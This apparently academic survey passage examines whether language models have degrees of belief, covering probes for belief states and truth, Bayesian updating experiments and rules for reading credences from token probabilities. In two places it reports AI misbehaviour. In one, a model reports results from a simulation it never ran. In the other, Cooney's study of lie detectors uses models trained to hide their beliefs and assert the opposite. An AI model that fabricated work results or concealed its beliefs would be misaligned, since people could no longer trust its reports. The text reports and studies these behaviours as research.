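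Some internal signals might look like degrees of confidence. Arghal and colleagues found that their probe gave several nearby squares a high probability of being the model's position. The model's moves fitted the map better when the researchers allowed for several candidate positions, and they took this as a sign that the model plans with a range of possibilities in mind. But if a move counts as correct whenever it suits one of the candidates, adding candidates can raise the score but not lower it. The whole grid was also visible, so the spread might reflect the probe's imprecision rather than uncertainty in the model.

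In the random-walk taxi model, the signal for the taxi's position varies in strength, and a weak signal makes mistakes more likely. But the strength does not behave as a credence about the taxi's position should. When Beckmann and colleagues changed only the destination, the signal got weaker in 87% of cases, even though the destination is no evidence about where the taxi is now.

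## Does predicting the next token require graded expectations about the world?

The moves in an Othello game determine where every disc is, so a model that tracks the board never has to be unsure about it. Most text leaves more uncertain. Someone reading a murder mystery does not know who did it, but what she expects the detective to say next depends on whom she suspects and how strongly. A language model that predicts the detective's words may need something like these graded suspicions. If so, the two explanations that Keeling and Street contrast would not exclude each other, because a model could not learn the statistical patterns well without also having graded expectations. The explanations would then be more closely connected than if they were just compatible descriptions of one system at different levels.

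### The argument from optimal prediction

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Text often depends on things it does not state, such as who the murderer is. These are its hidden states.
2. Different hidden states make different continuations likely.
3. The best prediction of the next token is therefore an average of the predictions for each hidden state, with more weight on the more probable ones.
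4. Training pushes a model towards the best prediction.
5. So a well-trained model tracks how probable each hidden state is.

A small example shows how far this gets us. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in the left room or the right room, and a text consists of reports about where it is. Each report is correct 80% of the time, independently of the others. If p is the probability that the object is on the left, the probability q that the next report is "left" is

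q = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

After one report of "left", Bayes' theorem gives p = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80, so q is 0.68. After a second such report, p = (0.8 × 0.8) / 0.68, or about 0.94, and q is about 0.76.

| Reports so far | Probability that the object is on the left | Probability that the next report is "left" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left | 0.80 | 0.68 |
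| Left, left | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Left, right | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Anyone who knows how reliable the reports are can also work out the probability of the room from the right probability of the token, since p = (q − 0.2) / 0.6.

This doesn't yet establish step 5. A short program could subtract the number of "right" reports from the number of "left" reports and look up its prediction in a table, with 0.50 for a difference of 0, 0.68 for 1 and 0.76 for 2. Its predictions would be perfect, and they would determine the probability of each room, but the program would not need to represent rooms. To find out whether a network tracks more than its next prediction, we need a case where the hidden state affects later tokens but not the next one.

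### Belief states in small networks

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied cases of this kind using hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and output a token at each step. One example outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this cycle. A reader who starts at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle she is.

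If she sees 0 1, the next digit must be the random one. If she sees 1 0, it is equally likely that the 0 was random and the next digit is 0, or that the 1 was random and the next digit is 1. Her prediction for the next digit is 50-50 in both cases. But if that digit turns out to be 0, the digit after it is certain to be 0 following 0 1 0, and certain to be 1 following 1 0 0.

A recurrent network carries forward only its internal state as it reads, so it would have to distinguish between the two cases from the start. Whether a transformer must do the same is less obvious, because it can look back at the earlier digits, and Shai and his co-authors treated this as a hypothesis to test.

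In their main experiment, they trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. For each sequence, they calculated the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. Each set of probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state, and for this process the points form a fractal. A linear probe on the network's final layer recovered the same fractal. When they shuffled which sequence went with which point, the probe put every sequence at the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not just a result of how the probe was trained.

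Their other experiment used a process that outputs two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The network's internal patterns still distinguished these states. Distances between the ideal belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's internal patterns, while distances between next-digit predictions accounted for only 31%. The probe could recover these states only from all the layers together, not from the final layer alone.

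This is good evidence that training on next-token prediction can give a network graded information that goes beyond the next token. It is weaker evidence that the network uses this information, because the researchers did not edit the network's activity or test whether it carried out Bayesian updating. They also mention a hand-built transformer, designed to solve the process with 36 belief states, in which a linear probe could not have found those states. So a network can predict well without representing the probabilities in an easily readable form.

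### How closely do networks follow the ideal?

Later experiments show that networks approximate the ideal, and how they do so matters for whether they have credences. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, starts from the average probabilities and adds a separate correction for each earlier token. In the two-room example, each report of "left" would add 0.3 to the starting value of 0.5. Two reports would give 1.1, which can't be a probability. In the networks they studied, later processing turned these sums into something close to the ideal.

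In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five hidden processes at once, with each token depending on all five. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions of internal activity, and tracking each process separately would take 10. The networks used about 11. When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, tracking the processes separately lost useful information, but the networks still learned to do that first and improved on it only with further training. A real model may therefore use a convenient approximation long before it reaches the best prediction. But in these experiments, the probabilities for each process corresponded one to one with predictions about its next output, as in the two-room example, so the results can't show that the networks tracked anything beyond those predictions.

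*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) reports a stranger result. Some processes can't be described with any finite list of hidden states, but have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum theory. Ordinary networks trained on these processes learned the compact description. Each internal state still determined the probability of every future sequence, but it was not a set of probabilities for a finite list of mutually exclusive possibilities. A credence of 0.94 that an object is on the left concerns one of two places where it might be, but it is hard to say what such a network would have a credence in, other than which tokens will come next.

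Small errors in prediction also affect the credence we infer from a token probability. If, after one report, a model gives the next report of "left" a probability of 0.70 instead of the correct 0.68, the formula implies a credence of 0.83 instead of 0.80. If the model gives it 0.85, the formula implies 1.08, which is too high to be a credence. The argument from optimal prediction concerns what a perfect predictor would have to track, so applying it to an imperfect predictor requires a further premise about how much of this it tracks.

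### From artificial processes to ordinary text

The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Natural language depends on vastly more, so any model of it would have to compress them. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tried a more realistic test. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while software pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. The current direction was the hidden state, and the text looked fairly ordinary.

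A new transformer was trained on these documents alone. A linear probe on its activity explained 49% of the variation in an ideal observer's probabilities. The probe identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. A probe on another network trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven explained 41% of the variation on the same documents. Most of the first probe's success therefore came from links between directions and the wording they produce, and learning how the direction moved around the ring added only a little.

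In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for similar structures in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Nobody knows the true hidden states for such text, so Levinson tested whether position within each candidate structure predicted the next token better than any single feature of that structure. Five of 13 candidates passed at least one version of the test, and none of three randomly assembled control groups did. Only one of the five also did well when Levinson tried to change the model's output by editing its activity. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

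*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler setting, in which Llama-3.2-1B was given long lists of random numbers. After about 100 numbers, its predictions closely matched the distribution the numbers came from. Probes could read the average of that distribution from the model's activity, and editing the activity shifted its predictions. This is causal evidence from a pretrained language model, which the 2024 study lacked. However, a model could spread its predictions widely without being uncertain about the average, just as someone certain that a die is fair would still give each face a probability of 1/6.

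*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) has a related problem. The researchers asked a model, after each sentence of a story, to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was on a scale from 0 to 10. Probes on the story text predicted the ratings, and editing the model's activity changed them. The researchers describe these ratings as beliefs, but the ratings may measure how happy the story is rather than how confident the model is that it is happy. A happiness rating of 3 may mean that the story is definitely a little happy, not that there is a 30% chance that it is happy.

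### Hidden states of the world or of the text?

The hidden states in these studies are also mostly facts about the text or how someone produced it. Levinson's candidates appear to concern things like grammatical person, formality and sentence structure. Jerpelea's hidden state is the direction in which software was pushing the writer. A model might have graded expectations about all of these without having any about where an object is.

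The two-room example has the same problem. A writer who tosses a fair coin to choose a favourite word, "left" or "right", and then uses it 80% of the time would produce text with exactly the same statistics, with no rooms or object involved. After two tokens of "left", the best probability for another "left" is still 0.76, but the 0.94 is now the probability that "left" is the writer's favourite word. As Shai and colleagues noted in 2024, infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same text, so good predictions alone can't show which one a network has learned about.

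Real text is less ambiguous because it connects the same fact to many kinds of sentence. Suppose some passages also say where someone found the object. After two reports of "left", a good model should give "left" a probability of 0.76 in the next report, but 0.94 in "she found it in the room on the". A model could store a separate table of answers for each kind of sentence, or it could estimate the probability that the object is on the left and use that for both. If researchers found a single graded state behind both predictions, and changing that state changed both predictions to match, it would be much harder to argue that the state was only about the writer's choice of words.

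### Do models update as Bayes' theorem requires?

A language model can also learn from examples in a prompt without its parameters changing. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that this ability is an expected result of pretraining. Training texts come from many sources, so a good predictor has to work out from the beginning of a text what sort of text it is. Researchers disagree about how closely this resembles Bayesian updating.

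*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gives the more favourable answer. The researchers showed several models, most with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, a series of coin flips and recorded the probability each model gave to heads on the next flip. The models started with a bias towards heads, but their predictions then moved roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. The fit was close only when the researchers gave older flips less weight. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best fit gave each flip 0.88 times the weight of the one after it, so a flip ten steps back had about 28% of the weight of the latest. For the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B, the figure was 0.31, so a flip two steps back had about a tenth of the weight of the latest.

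Discounting old evidence makes sense if the coin might change, and in this experiment it did change halfway through. But a model that relies almost entirely on the last two flips has hardly formed an opinion about the coin. Gupta and his co-authors say explicitly that they are describing the models' predictions and do not claim that the models themselves are Bayesian. A more recent coin test, *BayesBench* (2026), compares models with the rule

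(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips),

which gives 0.75 after eight heads in ten flips. The models usually moved in the right direction, but smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5 and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found much larger errors. Their models had to work out which of eight classes an invented protein belonged to by running experiments on it. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and how likely every result was for each class, and after each experiment the model had to give a new probability for every class. Without written reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right class a probability more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal agent.

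With reasoning switched on, newer models came very close to the exact answers, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B-it, matched the ideal agent throughout. In a harder version that had no exact formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation, but reported results from one it had not run. It matched the ideal agent once the researchers let it write and run code.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Gupta and his co-authors looked at how a model's predictions change with evidence, while Filbry and his co-authors asked models to calculate probabilities from a specification. A person can form sensible expectations about a coin without being able to apply Bayes' theorem in her head. People also misjudge evidence and still have credences, so a model's errors don't show that it has none. Those errors do weaken the argument from optimal prediction, because the further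 a model is from the ideal, the less we can infer about it from what an ideal predictor would track.

### When is a calculated probability a belief?

The success of models that reason or run code raises a different doubt, because on the mentalist view a number that a model writes down or computes along the way is not automatically a credence. A spreadsheet can apply Bayes' theorem to a medical test without having any opinion about the patient. Similarly, if a model calculates that an invented protein has a 90% chance of belonging to an invented class, the result is no more a belief about the world than a student's correct answer to an exercise about an imaginary disease.

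How the model uses the number matters more. In the protein test, the models' probabilities affected which experiments they ran next, so within the task they functioned partly as beliefs. The two-room example allows a stricter test. If the search times are the same as in the earlier search for a key, starting on the left is quicker on average only if the probability that the object is there is above 5/6. To find the object quickly, the model should therefore start on the right after one report of "left", when the probability is 0.80, and on the left after two, when it is 0.94. If the model instead acted on its probability that the next report will be "left", which rises only from 0.68 to 0.76, it would start on the right both times.

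## Do internal signals of truth amount to degrees of belief?

The two-room test measures only where a model searches. Researchers have also looked for beliefs inside models by training probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street count the success of these probes as some evidence for credences, so it matters what the probes detect.

### How a truth probe works

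Researchers train a truth probe on statements they have already labelled true or false. They run each statement through the language model and record the model's internal activity, usually at the last word, because the model hasn't processed the whole statement until then. The probe receives only this activity, not the words, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training moves the number closer to 1 for true statements and closer to 0 for false ones. The researchers then test the probe on new statements.

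In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on a model's internal activations to classify statements as true or false. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. Most came from tables of facts, and they made false statements by swapping in values from other rows. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to see whether it had found a signal that didn't depend on the subject. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLAMA2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing. When they showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it to judge a statement, it was right only about 54% of the time.

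Researchers expected to find a truth signal because it would help a model predict text. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer is likely to add that people used to believe this. After "The Earth orbits the sun", the writer is more likely to discuss the other planets next.

The probes did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Accuracy was 64% at the best layer, and the probes classified about 70% of the sentences as true, although fewer than half were. Accuracy rose to 71% when the threshold for counting a sentence as true was raised from 0.5 to about 0.88. So a score of 0.8 was best read as "true" for one set of sentences and "false" for another, whereas on a fixed scale of confidence it should mean the same for both.

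### What happened with negated sentences?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and then tested sentences containing "not". On scientific facts, probes trained on the other topics were right 81% to 83% of the time. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37% to 41% of the time, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have been right about 18% of the time, so the negation affected these probes, but not as it would affect a reader who understood it.

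More training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 labelled, negated statements about companies to the training set, and accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%.

They concluded that the original probes had probably learned to detect a feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences. They compared this to an image classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which then labels a cow on sand as a camel. A truth probe might similarly have learned to detect whether a sentence is commonly believed, or whether it is true and easy to check online. These possibilities are hard to rule out because researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and most of those are commonly believed and easy to check.

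A method from 2022, contrast-consistent search, avoids labels. Researchers give the probe a statement and its negation, and train it to give them different scores that add up to 1. If the scores are p and q, the penalty is

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)².

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes achieved a low penalty but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the model's last layer, the probe had simply learned to detect negation. Its average score was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it.

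These failures don't show that models lack a truth signal. *Truth is Universal* discusses the problem with negation and describes a newer classifier that distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. But better accuracy doesn't show what a probe detects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true. If that is right, a probe might give a high score to a falsehood that appeared often in the model's training data.

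### Could the signal be a desire?

Keeling and Street point out that even if a probe found a signal that reliably correlated with truth, the signal might not be a belief. It might be a desire, for example, if the model had stronger desires about true propositions than about false ones. Similarly, a football fan might always hope her team will win, and her team might win 70% of its matches. Someone who could read only her hopes could predict the winner 70% of the time, but her hopes are not beliefs about who will win.

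Developers train models to give accurate answers, so a model might mark some statements as suitable to assert, and those marks would also tend to correlate with truth. This raises the same problem as the idea that a model wants certain statements to be true, but it is less exotic, since it is hard to see why a model would want hydrogen to have an atomic number of 1.

To tell whether the signal is a belief, a desire or only a marker of what to assert, we need to know what it does. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) discusses the principle that a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Suppose a model is looking for a key, and researchers change its signal for "the key is in the left room" from false to true. If the signal is a belief, the model should look in the left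 room. If it is a desire, the model should look wherever it already thought the key was, and then take the key to the left room. If the signal only marks what to assert, the model might tell people the key is on the left but search on the right.

### Why isn't the probe's probability the model's confidence?

Keeling and Street also question whether a belief-like signal comes in degrees. A probe's score looks like a degree of confidence, but it is a property of the probe, so it doesn't show that the model's own signal is graded.

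Suppose a model marks every statement as simply true or false, and its marks are right 80% of the time. If half the statements are true, a probe that minimises its penalty will output 0.8 for each statement marked true and 0.2 for each statement marked false. These scores are perfectly calibrated because they reflect how reliable the marks are, even though the model has no state between true and false.

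Levinstein and Herrmann make a related point with an uncle whose share tips are nearly always wrong. His nephew can forecast prices very well by predicting the opposite of whatever he says. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's opinions, which he follows when he buys shares himself. Similarly, training rewards a probe for turning a model's activity into good forecasts, regardless of what the model itself does with that activity.

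Another problem with contrast-consistent search is that its penalty favours extreme scores. The penalty is 0.16 when a statement and its negation score 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.0001 when they score 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards near-certainty even if the model is unsure.

Some individual scores would also be strange as credences. One of Azaria and Mitchell's probes gave 0.9985 to "Jennifer Aniston is an actress" but only 0.64 to "Jennifer Aniston is a female person". Azaria and Mitchell acknowledge that detecting whether a model is sure of a statement may be more useful in practice, and that their method would need adjusting to do this.

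### Signals that pass one test and fail another

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed their four requirements (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) partly because each is too weak by itself. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were fairly accurate on simple statements but gave inconsistent scores to a statement and its negation. The contrast-consistent probes gave such pairs scores that added up to nearly 1, as probabilities should, but were hardly more accurate than guessing.

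A signal can also guide a model's behavior without being coherent. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the edit affected more than one sentence. But given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions.

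If the signal comes in degrees, its accuracy needs a different measure, such as the Brier score. The penalty is (1 − x)² for giving a probability of x to a true claim and x² for giving it to a false one. If 70% of a set of claims are true, the average penalty is 0.21 for a credence of 0.7 in each, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 and 0.30 for certainty. Credences that match the evidence get better scores, but the scores can't show whether the credences are the model's. The probe in the earlier example would score well by outputting 0.8 and 0.2, even though the model only marked claims as true or false.

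To test whether a model uses an internal signal of truth, researchers have to change the signal. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone is going out in the rain and asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's signal for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it recommends the newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the signal as a belief. The test is harder when we don't know what a model is trying to do, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would say different things.

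Uniformity is a more practical requirement. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern of activity that marked truth could differ between positive and negative statements, even when both were about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against a single truth signal. But they allow that a model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense, though researchers would find them harder to read. Failing the uniformity requirement is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing the use requirement.

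### What do newer probes show?

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four requirements. The large models' signals were strongly sensitive to truth, and pushing the models' activity along a direction found by a probe reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for individual attention heads, the small components that pass information between tokens.

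This is better evidence for belief than a probe's accuracy alone. Unlike the uncle, who ignores his nephew's forecasts, these models use the information that the probes read. But a signal with only two settings could also be accurate, work across subjects and change behaviour when someone switched it, so the results do little to resolve Keeling and Street's doubt about degrees.

Other recent results are less favourable to probes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, including two probes, on models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When prompts gave the models a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. The models' written reasoning revealed these beliefs, which carried over to new tasks. Both probes and a detector based on token probabilities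 did much worse on these models. Only the fourth detector, a judge that read the written reasoning, remained strong, with an accuracy of 82% (averaged over lies and honest answers), partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to confirm the beliefs.

Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. If these models did have hidden beliefs, the probes missed them. So a probe's failure to find hidden beliefs is not good evidence that a model has none.

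### Do truth signals vary with the evidence?

Two beliefs can seem equally strong but differ in how well they withstand questioning. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) imagine a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then less stable than its belief about Paris. To measure a belief's stability, they consider each of the other claims the model doesn't reject and check whether the belief's probability given that claim stays above a threshold. Stability is the share of claims for which it does, so a belief that stays above the threshold for 66 out of 75 claims has a stability of 0.88.

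They used probes to estimate these probabilities in 12 models, on statements about cities, medical treatments and the meanings of words. To estimate the conditional probabilities, they gave each model sentences of the form "Given x, P". Average stability for a typical model was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for treatments and 0.74 for words. A belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

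They then matched beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model three times about each one. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for the less stable beliefs moved more on average. Many differences were small or uncertain, and only 11 combinations had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. Still, the stability measure seems to provide some information about how a model will respond that the single probability does not.

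The probabilities were also close to coherent. Hardly any pairs of claims had probabilities that fit together exactly, but adjusting them, typically by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, would have fixed this. Dies and her co-authors say that the probabilities are estimates from the model's activity, not direct observations of its credences. They trained the basic probe on statements labelled true, false or neither. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. No label meant "probably true", so the degrees may again come from the probe rather than the model.

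The measure also can't show whether a model becomes more confident when the evidence improves. In the three-valued logic it uses, a coherent model can't assign a higher probability to "given x, P" than to P, so new information can lower support for a belief or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

The evidence of continuous change is clearer for other kinds of signal. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes a reproduction of the experiment in which Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers. As one property of the distribution the numbers were drawn from changed gradually, the model's internal activity moved along a smooth curve. But this signal concerns the numbers, and need not reflect how confident the model is of any claim about them.

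A more direct test would use a single claim, such as that the object is in the left room. Researchers could train a probe on clear cases, then give the model the reports from the two-room example. If the signal represented a degree of belief, it should rise from 0.50 to 0.80 after one report of "left" and to 0.94 after two. If it jumped from false to true at the first report and stayed there, it would look more like plain belief.

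### What else does belief require?

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein check language models against five conditions taken from different theories:

- The state carries information about the world.
- It helps to cause the system's behaviour.
- It takes part in reasoning that follows familiar patterns.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents, as when a model's representations of colours are related in the way the colours are.
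- It came about through a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

They argue that models meet all five. They also reply to the objections that models can't represent the world because they have only received text, and that memorisation and shortcuts explain everything models do.

However, they think that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Whether a chatbot has these depends on whether its outputs are consistent enough to be best explained as attempts to achieve goals. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Even decisive evidence from games would not complete the case for credences, because none of the five conditions requires degrees of belief. A map of a building that represents no uncertainty could meet all five, and a model could use it to pursue a goal.

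Chalmers proposes a more ambitious project called thought logging. A thought logger would record a system's attitudes over time, including what it aims at, what it judges to be true and how confident it is. A chess program's log might show a goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will achieve it. Nobody has a reliable way to produce such a log, and Chalmers doubts that current probes extend easily to goals or probabilities. To train a probe for credences in the usual way, researchers would need statements already labelled with the model's confidence in them, which is what the probe is supposed to measure.

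Probes also read a model's activity while it processes a particular text. Chalmers distinguishes active judgments, which a network would encode in its activity, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its parameters. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. A probe could reveal at most a judgment the model makes while processing the text, and further tests would have to show that the judgment reflects a standing belief.

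Chalmers suggests that researchers can avoid some of the dispute about minds by using a broader notion of attitude. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. A researcher could then say that a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a claim without deciding whether the model has a mind. This might be enough to predict and explain much of what the model does. But the attributions that Keeling and Street discuss could still be false, because they think researchers who make them mean the same kind of mental state that people have.

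## Can token probabilities and stated percentages be read as credences?

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next, and most models will state a percentage when asked. Keeling and Street doubt that these numbers are credences. If they were, researchers could read a model's credences from its output and would not need to use probes or infer credences from what the model can do. Token probabilities are assigned to pieces of text, whereas credences are about propositions, so we need a rule that connects the two. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle and consider three candidates.

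### Three bridge principles

Suppose a model reads "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and gives these invented probabilities to the first token of its answer:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 |
| Sure | 0.06 |
| Absolutely | 0.04 |
| No | 0.15 |
| Probably | 0.12 |
| Unsure | 0.08 |
| Unrelated tokens, such as "triangle" | 0.05 |

The simple bridge principle identifies the model's credence in a proposition X with the probability of "Yes":

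cr(X) = P(Yes) = 0.50.

But "Sure" and "Absolutely" also affirm the proposition. If some probability moved from "Yes" to "Sure", the principle would imply that the model had become less confident, even though only its choice of words had changed.

The additive principle therefore adds up all the affirmative tokens:

cr(X) = P(Yes) + P(Sure) + P(Absolutely) = 0.60.

By the same method, the model's credence that Fincher did not direct the film is 0.15, so the two credences add up to 0.75 instead of 1. Part of the shortfall is the 0.05 probability on unrelated tokens like "triangle".

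The normalised principle leaves out everything except affirmations and denials. If A is the total probability of the affirmative tokens and D the total for the negative ones, then

cr(X) = A / (A + D) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80.

This principle counts "Yes" and "No" because of what they mean. Keeling and Street object that "Probably" and "Unsure" also express attitudes to the proposition, so ignoring them is arbitrary. The principle can also give strange results. A second model that gives "Unsure" a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.04 and "No" 0.01 would have the same credence, 0.80.

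We could try to include the hedges by counting an affirmation as 1, "Probably" as 0.7, "Unsure" as 0.5 and a denial as 0. The first model's weighted average, excluding unrelated tokens, would be 0.76. But 0.7 is our guess at the confidence that "Probably" expresses, while 0.12 is the probability that the model produces the word. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine these two scales into one degree of confidence.

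### Wording, temperature and sampling

Even if a principle accounted for every token, the credences it gave would depend on how we worded the question. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" are the same question in different words, but a model may assign different probabilities to the answers. We would have to choose one wording as the right one or find a reason to combine the probabilities from several.

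The probabilities also depend on the temperature, T, a setting the user chooses. The program divides each token's score by T before softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model could answer only "Yes" or "No", with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. The model's parameters are the same in all three cases, so its credences presumably are too.

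If researchers count repeated answers, the result depends on the sampling method. In top-p sampling, the program picks only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability is at least a threshold p. With a threshold of 0.75, the model in this example would answer "Yes" 100 times out of 100. Top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, would give the same result with k = 1. The program also samples the tokens in a percentage that the model states, so a single report of "75%" is partly a matter of chance.

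Keeling and Street suggest avoiding these distortions by using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the full distribution. They think this makes repeated answers a more promising guide to credences than single reports or token probabilities. But they point out that nobody has explained why the spread of a model's answers should reflect its credences.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

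Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a definition with the same form as the normalised principle. They start from what they call the Minimal Assent Connection, the idea that a model assents to p when it gives a high enough probability to "yes" after "Is it the case that p?". To turn this into a degree, they add up the probabilities of all the ways to assent, as(p), and all the ways to dissent, ds(p), including longer phrases such as "I couldn't agree more". Then

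cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Adding up the probabilities of the ways to assent solves the problem with the simple principle, and dividing by the total solves the problem with the additive one. Both sums leave out hedged answers because of a norm about hedging: a speaker should say "I'm certain" only if her credence is very high. We can check whether a model follows this norm only if we measure its credence without counting its hedges.

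This is a good reason to distinguish the two, but it doesn't show that the ratio measures confidence. For the model that nearly always answers "Unsure", the definition still gives 0.80, based on the 5% of cases in which the model takes a side. Hofweber and his co-authors could say that this model has a credence of 0.80 and hedges inappropriately. Someone else could say that it has no settled opinion about the film, and the definition gives us no way to decide who is right.

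Their definition avoids the problem of wording by fixing a single question. They also say that a model can have credences even if its assent to "not p" doesn't match its dissent from p, although a rational model's would match. A mismatch is therefore a reason to doubt the model's rationality, not the measurement. The definition uses probabilities rather than sampled answers, so top-p and top-k sampling don't affect it, but we still have to fix the temperature.

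The definition also assumes that the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text, including false text, so they conclude that a model with no further training generally has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give its internal states the aim of being true. They acknowledge that human feedback may instead reward what the raters think is true.

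Suppose 80% of writers answer a question with "Yes" and 20% with "No". A pretrained model that predicts them perfectly will give "Yes" a probability of 0.80, even if it has learned enough to settle the question, because 0.80 is the correct prediction about writers. So we can't read credences from token probabilities without first establishing that the model has beliefs and that these probabilities express them. Hofweber and his co-authors also limit their account to revealed belief, because the account would give the wrong answer for a model that lies.

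### Do the numbers obey the rules of probability?

If a model's token probabilities or stated percentages are credences, they should at least roughly obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. Her total Brier penalty, a measure of inaccuracy, is 0.45 if it rains and 0.65 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would give her lower penalties either way, 0.405 and 0.605. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the rules of probability, some set that obeys them is more accurate whatever happens. Hofweber and his co-authors conclude that models trained to be truthful, like people, ought to obey these rules.

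Early chatbots did not. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. Each model gave separate probabilities for A, for B and for combinations of the two. They then checked sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B).

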